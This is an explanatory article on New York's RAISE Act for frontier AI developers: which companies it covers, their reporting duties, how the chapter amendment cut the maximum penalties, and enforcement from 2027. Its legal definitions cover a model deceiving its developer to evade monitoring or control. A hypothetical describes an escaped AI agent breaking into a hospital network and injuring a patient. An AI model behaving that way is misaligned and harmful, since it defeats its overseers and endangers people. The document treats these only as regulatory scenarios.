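# Civil penalties under New York's RAISE Act and their reduction by the chapter amendment

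## What does the RAISE Act require, and who can be fined under it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that covers the most powerful general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Once the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a company that meets its definition of a "large frontier developer" may have to pay a civil penalty if it violates the Act. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. A civil penalty is money owed to the state for breaking a law, and it does not require a criminal conviction. Smaller developers also have duties under the Act, but the attorney general cannot seek this penalty from them.

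### One name, two texts

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. The Senate approved it on June 12, 2025, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on the condition that the legislature would then change it, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. Companies will have to obey the amended version in 2027.

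Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) explains that the governor signs a bill as it stands, and in return the legislature passes a separately numbered bill that amends it. Suppose the legislature votes to lower a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000, but the governor would accept only $12,000. If the governor signs on the promise of a follow-up bill, the limit is $2,000 until the governor signs that second bill, and $12,000 afterwards. The deal is only a handshake agreement, though Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which a chapter amendment had failed. Hochul also agreed to a chapter amendment on the same day for the Trapped at Work Act, which Littler describes as restricting agreements that make workers repay their employers for leaving early.

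The chapter amendment to the RAISE Act replaced nearly all of it. City & State (2025) reported that legislators had agreed to what was essentially a rewrite based on a California law, SB 53. The follow-up bill, S8828, was introduced on January 6, 2026, and passed the second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It repeals the article of the General Business Law that the earlier bill had created and replaces it with a new article under the same title (New York State Senate, 2026). The maximum penalties are $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 text, and $1 million and $3 million in the amended Act. Articles that give the higher figures, such as one on JD Supra, describe the 2025 text.

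The 2025 text seems to have been in force for about a week, at least on paper. It was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law on December 19, 2025, which was March 19, 2026. S8828 moved the start to January 1, 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after March 19, and the original bill remained law until she did.

### Which companies the amended Act covers

Coverage depends on the computing power used to train a model and on its developer's revenue. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks.

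A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one, so the duties can start before a model is finished. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The text does not limit this to revenue from AI or from New York, so a frontier developer that earns little itself still counts as large if its affiliates bring the total above $500 million. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 would become a large frontier developer in January 2028.

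Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers. It is less clear whether a company that further trains another developer's model is one. The operations used to train the "preceding foundation model" count toward the total, and the Act does not specify who must have carried them out. Read literally, this could turn a company that does a modest amount of fine-tuning on someone else's frontier model into a frontier developer. The state office that administers the Act could settle the question by regulation.

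The Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register. However, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes, neither the Act nor the state's announcement names any company, so each developer has to work out from the definitions whether it is covered.

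The Act has two exemptions. The first covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State, but only for academic research on AI models. Universities in other states do not qualify. The second covers the Empire AI consortium and a related institute. Empire AI is a state initiative that supplies computing power. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that its recipients include a new research center at Binghamton University.

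### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties depend on the term *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The size of the harm is not enough. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

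- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion dollars.

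A *critical safety incident* is one of four events. In the first, someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. In the second, a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. In the third, a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury. In the fourth, a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

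Deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident that can occur before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been injured, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident, and the Act would not require the developer to report it.

### The duties

The amended Act regulates what developers write down, publish and report, and it requires large developers to follow their own written plans. It does not prohibit developers from releasing a model that carries a catastrophic risk.

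| Duty | Frontier developers below the revenue line | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes, with basic facts | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments added |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about their own framework |
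| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No | Yes, every three months by default |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the oversight costs | No | Yes |

A smaller developer's transparency report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers may include this information in a system card or model card, the documents they already tend to publish alongside a model. They may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security,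 but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A developer must produce a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model used only by the developer's own staff therefore requires no such report. Large frontier developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the state accepts. Smaller developers have no equivalent duty, so the state could remain unaware of a powerful model that one of them uses only in-house until a critical safety incident occurs.

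The *frontier AI framework* is the published document in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer takes in response, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the response to critical safety incidents. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within thirty days. The Act doesn't set capability thresholds or prescribe safeguards, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act. Large frontier developers therefore have some reason to promise little, because they write much of the standard that the state can penalize them for breaking.

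A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so it cannot extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion. If the incident could soon cause death or serious physical harm, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Pozza and colleagues read this alert as an addition to the 72-hour report. The state may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, and developers may then follow that rule instead, provided they send New York copies of their reports.

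The ban on false statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current *disclosure statement*, which is in effect a registration. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contact persons and principal owners. The principal owners of a privately held company are those who hold 5 percent or more, or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model passes to someone else or the information materially changes.

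### The gap between duty and penalty

New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the penalty clause in the state's online code, lets the attorney general bring a civil action against "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. No similar clause covers anyone else.

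Suppose two companies each train a frontier model and lose control of it, someone dies as a result, and neither company reports it, so both break the 72-hour rule. The first company had revenues of $600 million in the preceding year, and the second had $400 million. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the first company but nothing from the second under this clause.

Some accounts of the Act are unclear about which developers must report incidents and which can be fined. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described incident reporting as covering "both big and small models," but the amended Act distinguishes developers by revenue, and every model it covers is above the same computing threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine list the penalties among provisions for all frontier developers and write of "fines starting at $1 million." Under the statute,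 the fine for a first violation is "not to exceed" $1 million, and a court could impose far less. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) correctly states that every frontier developer must report incidents but only large ones can face civil actions.

The Act provides no other way to make a smaller developer pay for staying silent. The separate penalty of $1,000 a day concerns disclosure statements, which smaller developers do not have to file. The Act also creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue over a breach of the Act itself. Any sanction would have to come from other laws, whose duties and remedies the Act leaves unchanged.

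The gap's importance depends on how many companies fall into it. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is expensive, so most companies that can afford it probably have large revenues or a parent company with them. The most likely exceptions are start-ups that have raised a lot of money from investors but sold little so far.

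## How and why were the maximum penalties cut?

The first version of the RAISE Act tied the penalty to what a developer had spent on training instead of setting a fixed maximum, so the largest AI companies could have owed far more than $10 million. Legislators switched to fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million in June 2025, shortly before they voted on the bill. In December, Governor Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million.

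### From a percentage to a fixed sum

Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on March 27. The bill set the maximum penalty at 5 percent of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. Compute cost meant the price of the computing power used in training, at average US cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated this cost itself and reported it to the attorney general once a year.

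Under the bill, a developer that retaliated against employees for warning of serious risks could also owe each of them up to $10,000. To prevent evasion, the bill voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and it required courts to hold affiliated companies liable if the group had structured itself to avoid paying.

None of these provisions is in the 2025 text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that, according to Bores, the whistleblower section was deleted because his office believed New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in it.

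The Senate reprinted the bill with changes on June 3 (print A) and again on June 9 (print B), according to the bill history in PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. Print B, which the Senate passed by 58 votes to 1 on June 12, contains the fixed sums, but it is unclear which print introduced them. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced*, an entry labeled as print A of the Assembly's version, still lists the 15 percent and the $10,000, which suggests that print B made the change. But the entry describes the bill's introduction on March 5, so its summary may come from the original text.

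Print B also lacks the annual outside audit and the annual report of compute costs that accompanied it. The original bill needed that report because it calculated the penalty as a percentage of the cost "as reported by the large developer." Legislators may have moved to fixed sums because the report was no longer required, but that is only an inference from the two texts.

The fixed sums equal 5 percent and 15 percent of $200 million. The switch therefore raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million on compute and lowered it for those that had spent more. Each table cell gives the maximum for a first violation, then a later one, for a developer that all three texts cover.

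| Total compute cost | March 2025 bill | 2025 text | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million / $15 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |
| $200 million | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million / $150 million | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million |

Both 2025 versions covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, so the top row shows the lowest maximums the percentages could have produced. The amended Act's maximums are a fifth of those, and a fiftieth of what the March bill would have allowed for a developer with $1 billion in compute costs. Under the percentages, the maximums would also have risen over time as each new frontier model added to a developer's total compute costs.

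### The dispute over $10 million and $30 million

Five days after the vote, the trade association NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued that the bill's standards were too vague to carry such large penalties. The bill required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk, but nobody can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, so developers would face "massive liability" for what other people did with their models. Hedger compared this to holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds.

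The 2025 text partly met this objection. It attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The developer could also argue in court that someone else was responsible. Still, no company could have known exactly what counted as an unreasonable risk until courts had decided some cases.

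Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted. This somewhat overstates the power, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. But the threat of a lawsuit alone can change what a company does.

Hedger's vagueness argument was strongest against the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, both of which the amendment later removed. It is much easier to tell whether a company published a document or reported an incident within 72 hours, so the argument does little to justify low penalties under the amended Act.

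In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned that minor, technical violations could bring multi-million-dollar fines, which he considered a real risk to smaller companies. Anthropic had no official position on the bill, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Gounardes replied that the criticism "misses the mark," because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. Bores publicly called parts of Clark's statement misleading.

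Clark was right that the 2025 text set the same maximum for every violation. A developer that reported an incident a day late faced the same $10 million maximum as one that released a dangerous model. But courts had to base the penalty on the violation's severity, so a large fine for a technical mistake was unlikely. Gounardes was right that the penalties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute.

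For a company just above that line, however, the move to fixed sums had doubled the maximum for a first violation from $5 million to $10 million. A percentage would have addressed Clark's concern better. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic itself later proposed rules for frontier developers with civil penalties that would be tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Supporters of the bill argued that AI companies have a strong incentive to take shortcuts on their safety plans, and that a law has to counter that incentive. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, which reported this argument, also cited polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill. The argument supports a substantial penalty, but it does not show that $10 million is the right amount.

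### The governor's rewrite

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on December 9, 2025, almost six months after passing it. That week she sent back a "redline," a marked-up copy with her proposed changes. It replaced the entire bill with wording nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

David Dayen in *The American Prospect* and Issie Lapowsky in *Transformer* both reported a $1 million cap on penalties, which they learned of from people who had read the redline. Dayen reported that the cap applied to any violation, so Hochul's opening offer had no higher maximum for repeat violations. The cap matched the one in SB 53.

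Hochul had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) described a stalemate in which legislators understood the redline as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and their leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law, which made a veto look likely.

The two sides reached a deal in time for Hochul to sign on December 19. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) listed what the legislators had recovered. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days in Hochul's proposal, and the period would begin as soon as they reasonably believed one had occurred. They would also have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as in the California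 wording. A new state office would oversee the law.

The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation was another gain for the legislators, if the reports about the redline are accurate. The bill they passed set the maximum at $30 million, Hochul's offer cut it to $1 million, and the deal raised it to $3 million.

This explains why accounts of the outcome seem to conflict. The sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, wrote in a press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that the law "increases fines to $3 million dollars for repeat violations." They presented this as one of its advantages over California's law and did not mention their own bill's maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which were still in the text Hochul had signed that day.

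Lawyers and policy analysts mostly compared the deal with the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* described a reduction from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. MultiState called the new fines "an order of magnitude lower." Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, called the stakes "modest." The sponsors' statement is accurate as a comparison with California, but their press release does not mention that the maximum for repeat violations had fallen by 90 percent.

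### Why Hochul wanted lower penalties

Hochul gave her official reasons in approval memorandum No. 76, which she issued when she signed the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine quote her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Berman and Oberfield quote a longer passage, in which she listed changes such as standardized criteria for published frameworks. In these passages she explained why she wanted clearer duties but did not mention penalties, and making a law clearer does not require lowering its penalties.

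The wish to match California is a better explanation. Hochul said that the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states," according to Axios. Julie Samuels, the head of the New York technology industry group Tech:NYC, had argued that the two states would in effect create a national standard if New York adopted a framework similar to California's. Hochul's redline copied most of SB 53, so the $1 million cap may simply have been copied along with the rest of the text.

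But uniformity is a stronger reason for having the same duties than for having the same penalties, because a company can follow one set of procedures in both states even if New York's penalties are higher. The final deal departs from California's flat cap, and the industry group still welcomed it. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy." Berman and Oberfield also list the penalty amounts among the key provisions that Hochul negotiated, and write that she pressed them "substantially downward." This suggests that she wanted lower penalties for their own sake and didn't just inherit them from California's text.

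Critics blamed industry money. Lapowsky reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the week of the redline, the political group Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores, then a candidate for Congress. The group, whose funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised to spend $100 million on elections. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul.

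The evidence that this money caused the cut is circumstantial. One anonymous source told Lapowsky of a "gut reaction" that the political group had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions. Supporters of the bill had also raised money for Hochul, including $250,000 at an event Bores held. Lapowsky's sources also said the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, because the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Industry groups wanted a law closer to SB 53 and got one, but none of these reports connects a donation or a meeting to the penalty figures.

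### The eight days before the amendment

Hochul signed the lower maximums into law on March 27, 2026, eight days after the 2025 text's own start date.

Legal commentators gave different start dates for the law. In December, Berman and Oberfield wrote that it would be enforceable 90 days after signing, "this coming spring." The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published on January 2, distinguished the statute "as literally enacted" from the agreed changes, but gave January 1, 2027 as the start date. Neither article discusses what would happen if the amendment came after the ninetieth day.

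The $10 million and $30 million maximums formally applied during those eight days. A large developer that released a frontier model on March 20 without a written safety protocol would have broken the law as it then stood. S8828 does not mention earlier violations. A lawsuit over that period seems very unlikely, because the governor and the legislature had agreed months earlier to postpone the law.

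### What else changed for the attorney general

The amendment also removed a ban on large developers deploying frontier models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the 2025 text defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Under that text, if a developer violated the ban or any other duty in the same section, the attorney general could seek an injunction (a court order to stop) or a declaration that the company was violating the law, as well as a penalty. The amended Act's penalty section does not mention injunctions or declarations.

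Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with making biological weapons, and the developer releases it anyway with few safeguards. Under the 2025 text, the attorney general could have asked a court to halt the release and sought a civil penalty of up to $10 million. Under the amended Act, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million if the developer left the test results out of its transparency report, or if it had promised in its framework to withhold such a model.

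Some descriptions of the law did not reflect the loss of injunctions. Skadden's January alert, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), listed injunctive and declaratory relief among the remedies. This matched the text Hochul had signed, but not S8828. The attorney general may still be able to obtain an injunction under another New York law, since the Act leaves other remedies in place.

Fewer events can now lead to a penalty for failing to report. The amended Act no longer requires a developer to report a theft of model weights that injured nobody, which the 2025 text required if the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

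The amendment also exempted some companies from the penalties. The 2025 text had no revenue threshold, so a start-up that had spent $150 million on compute for its frontier models and earned $50 million a year could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation. It also covered some models trained on the output of a larger frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation. Lapowsky reported that this provision was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, but it would have applied to DeepSeek only if the company had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

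A few changes help the attorney general. The 2025 text banned false or misleading statements only if the developer made them knowingly. The amended Act drops that condition and has only the good-faith exception. It also makes a company's failure to comply with its own framework a separate violation. The 2025 text required developers to "implement" a safety protocol but did not separately penalize departures from it.

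## How will penalties be imposed from January 2027?

From January 1, 2027, New York will be able to penalize a large frontier developer in two ways. The attorney general can sue for the penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can charge $1,000 a day without going to court, but only for problems with a developer's disclosure statement.

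Only a court can impose the larger penalties, and only if the attorney general sues, but some accounts confuse this process with DIGIT's role. Chip Dispatch called DIGIT's registration portal "the enforcement mechanism for the RAISE Act" right after giving the $1 million and $3 million figures. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) may have added to the confusion by describing DIGIT as an office that would oversee the "implementation and enforcement" of the state's AI laws.

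### What the attorney general has to prove

New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) penalizes four failures: a missing or non-compliant document, a false statement, an unreported incident and a breach of the developer's own framework. An incomplete document, such as a framework that omits one of its ten required subjects, can be non-compliant. A late incident report presumably counts as a failure to report "as required."

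Some duties in the Act are not on this list. For example, a developer would not face this penalty for destroying the unredacted version of a document too early. It would also not face the penalty for skipping the yearly review of its framework, unless it had committed to that review in the framework.

The law excuses a false statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. If an executive sincerely said that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, but the company's own tests had shown that it could, the statement would probably not be reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that forgot to report an incident cannot use it.

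The developer may argue that another person or factor was responsible for any harm. This argument has limited use, because the developer can owe a penalty for a missing document or a broken promise even if nobody was hurt. It matters most when the two sides disagree about whether an event was a critical safety incident, since three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm.

### A late report, from incident to judgment

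Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large frontier developer loses control of an AI agent during an internal test. The agent breaks into a hospital's network and switches off a monitoring system, and a patient is injured. By 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the company's engineers know about the loss of control and the injury. That is enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, so the company has until 10 a.m. on Friday, March 5, to report it. Its lawyers spend the next week debating whether the event qualifies, and the company reports it on March 12, a week late.

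The report goes to DIGIT, which must review it. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, DIGIT must also "consider" passing such reports to the attorney general, but it does not have to pass them on. The attorney general could also learn of the delay from an employee or from the hospital. Members of the public can report incidents to DIGIT, although DIGIT may choose not to review their reports.

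The attorney general, the only person who can sue under the Act, then brings a case. She has to show that the company is a large frontier developer, that the agent ran on a frontier model covered by the Act, that the loss of control caused the injury, and that the company knew enough by Tuesday morning for the reporting deadline to start running. The last point is probably the hardest to prove, because the evidence is in the company's internal messages.

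The company replies that the hospital's outdated software caused the injury. If the court agrees that the loss of control did not cause the injury, there was no critical safety incident of this kind and the claim fails. If the court disagrees, it sets a penalty of up to $1 million based on the severity of the violation. The company did eventually report, which should help it, but the week's delay should count against it because the state could not warn other hospitals during that time. The Act gives the judge no way to tell whether $50,000 or $900,000 is the right amount.

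The two sides could also settle before any judgment. In that case, the questions below might remain unanswered for years.

### What counts as one violation?

The Act does not define "violation," and the definition affects how much a developer can owe. If a developer publishes a framework that leaves out three of the ten required subjects and corrects it after sixty days, this could count as one violation (one non-compliant document), three (one for each missing subject) or sixty (one for each day).

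Counting documents fits the wording best, because the penalty clause refers to a failure to publish "a compliant document." Counting days fits worst, because the section on disclosure statements sets a penalty "for each day" and the legislature did not use those words in section 1427. Other New York laws also specify the unit. The state's data breach law, for instance, allows up to $20 for each failed notification, with a ceiling of $250,000.

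Each unreported incident is probably a separate violation, and so is each missing transparency report, since a developer must publish one for every new model. Violations of a developer's own framework are harder to count. If a developer promised to test every model for dangerous capabilities and released three models without testing them, a court could find three violations or only one.

The late report raises a similar problem. If the escaped agent could still have hurt other patients on Tuesday, the company also had to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Missing both deadlines might count as two violations, even though they arose from the same event.

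Older case law favors developers here. In *Griffin v. Interurban Street Railway* (1904), New York's highest court let a passenger recover only one penalty for all the transfers refused before the lawsuit, because it required clear wording before penalties could add up. But the plaintiff in that case was a private person who would have kept the money. The attorney general could also reply that a maximum "per subsequent violation" is clear wording, since it plainly provides for more than one penalty.

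### Does "subsequent" require an earlier judgment?

The $3 million maximum applies to each "subsequent violation," which could mean any violation after the first. A developer that failed to report incidents in March and June 2027 could then owe up to $1 million for the first failure and up to $3 million for the second, even if the attorney general sued over both in the same case. The phrase could also mean that the higher maximum applies only after a court has found a first violation, in which case each failure would carry a maximum of $1 million.

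The wording favors the first reading, because section 1427 does not mention an earlier judgment or penalty. New York's legislature has explicitly required an earlier penalty elsewhere. The state's Public Health Law allows a higher penalty for certain repeat violations only within twelve months of a violation for which the state had already assessed a penalty.

The best argument for the second reading is fairness. A higher penalty makes most sense for a company that has ignored a warning, and a company that misunderstood the Act might make the same mistake twice before anyone pointed it out. Courts also tend to read unclear penalty clauses narrowly. The sponsors describe the $3 million maximum as for "repeat violations", which fits both readings.

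Courts seem more likely to adopt the first reading, but the outcome is uncertain. On either reading, the clause has no time limit, so a violation in 2035 could count as subsequent to one in 2027. The violations apparently don't have to be of the same kind either, so a late incident report could raise the maximum penalty for a misleading statement made years later.

### How will courts measure severity?

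The penalty amount depends on "the severity of the violation," but the Act lists no factors for judging it. A court would probably consider how long the violation lasted, whether the developer hid it, and what harm followed. These factors can conflict. Filing a report one day late after fifty deaths may be a less serious violation than deliberately hiding a minor injury, even though the incident itself was far worse.

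It is also unclear whether a court could set a higher penalty because the developer is rich. The clause refers to the severity of the violation but not to the developer's size or profits. A large company could therefore argue that it should pay the same as a smaller one for the same conduct.

DIGIT could clarify some of this. Section 1429 allows it to adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed," and these could explain, for example, what makes a document compliant. But the court decides the amount of the penalty, so a rule on severity might have limited effect.

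### The $1,000-a-day penalty

If a large frontier developer fails to file its disclosure statement, or files false information and does not correct it, section 1428 lets DIGIT charge $1,000 for each day the failure continues. DIGIT must first give the developer notice and hold a hearing. The developer could then challenge the decision in court, as is generally possible with decisions by New York agencies.

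A developer that files 90 days late could owe $90,000. Daily penalties would take 1,000 days, or almost three years, to total $1 million. A developer that has not paid its share of DIGIT's costs can also owe "an amount equal to the assessments owed." This may mean only the debt itself, in which case the Act adds no penalty for paying late.

A developer that never registers may face more than the daily penalty. That penalty applies in addition to any other under the same article of the Act, and a disclosure statement is arguably a document that the developer must "transmit." If so, the attorney general could also seek up to $1 million. This reading is plausible, but no court has considered it.

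Filing is also a condition of operating in New York, but section 1428 does not explicitly give DIGIT the power to shut down an unregistered developer. When the portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to give TechCrunch details of what the state would do to companies that fail to register, according to Chip Dispatch.

The section also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It penalizes anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, but the Act defines only a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer." A court would probably read the phrase as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, though a company facing the penalty could contest that reading.

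### Can the attorney general stop a developer?

The amended Act has no injunction clause, but section 1424 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law." The most useful of these may be section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which Attorney General Letitia James used in her civil fraud case against Donald Trump. It lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business and to order restitution and damages. It also lets the attorney general issue subpoenas, which would help in finding out what a developer's engineers knew and when.

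The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so how section 63(12) would apply to it can only be inferred. A violation of the Act is illegal conduct by a business, so a developer that keeps violating it seems to fall within section 63(12). A court could then order the developer to publish its framework, report an incident or keep a promise in the framework. A single late report might not be enough, since section 63(12) requires repeated or persistent illegality.

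The legislature removed the clause that gave the power to seek injunctions, but left in place a general law that already allowed similar orders. A developer would object that the removal was deliberate and that a general law should not restore the power. This is a serious argument, but section 1424 weakens it.

Section 63(12) would not fully replace what the legislature removed, because it lets courts stop only conduct that is already illegal, and the amended Act does not ban the release of dangerous models. A court could probably block a release if the developer had not registered, or had promised in its framework to withhold such a model. But if the developer had filed its papers, described the danger honestly and made no such promise, the court would have no violation of the Act to stop.

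Section 63(12) applies to any person in business, so it could matter more for smaller frontier developers, which the attorney general cannot sue for the Act's civil penalties. If a smaller developer repeatedly hid critical safety incidents, the attorney general could probably ask a court to order it to report them, although section 63(12) itself provides no civil penalty.

She also has powers that don't depend on the RAISE Act. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), her office can pursue companies for poor data security under the state's SHIELD Act, and for privacy violations, hacking and fraud under other laws.

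### Preparations for enforcement

On November 17, 2026, James announced the new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its head is Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists duties beyond the RAISE Act, including work under laws on chatbots and suicide and on harmful intimate images.

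Two months earlier, James had asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous. Her alert did not name any company or investigation. Such tips could be essential to enforcement because many violations take place inside a company. Anyone can see that a framework is missing from a website, but usually only an employee would know that the company skipped a test it had promised to run.

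DIGIT is also new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the Act takes effect, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Gilman had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large frontier developers must register by January 1. The new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

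The public may see little of this work. New York's public records law will not apply to incident reports or to summaries of internal risk assessments. DIGIT must publish annual reports starting in 2028, but these will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents. The public may therefore first learn from a lawsuit which company failed to report something.

### Changes planned for 2027

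The penalties could change soon after the Act takes effect. Hochul said in September that the state was already looking for ways to strengthen the Act, including a "kill switch" that would let companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this an about-face for a governor who had weakened the bill a year earlier. On November 24, Hochul said she would include a package of AI proposals in her January State of the State agenda (Clark, 2026, *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda*). It is not yet clear whether she will propose higher penalties.

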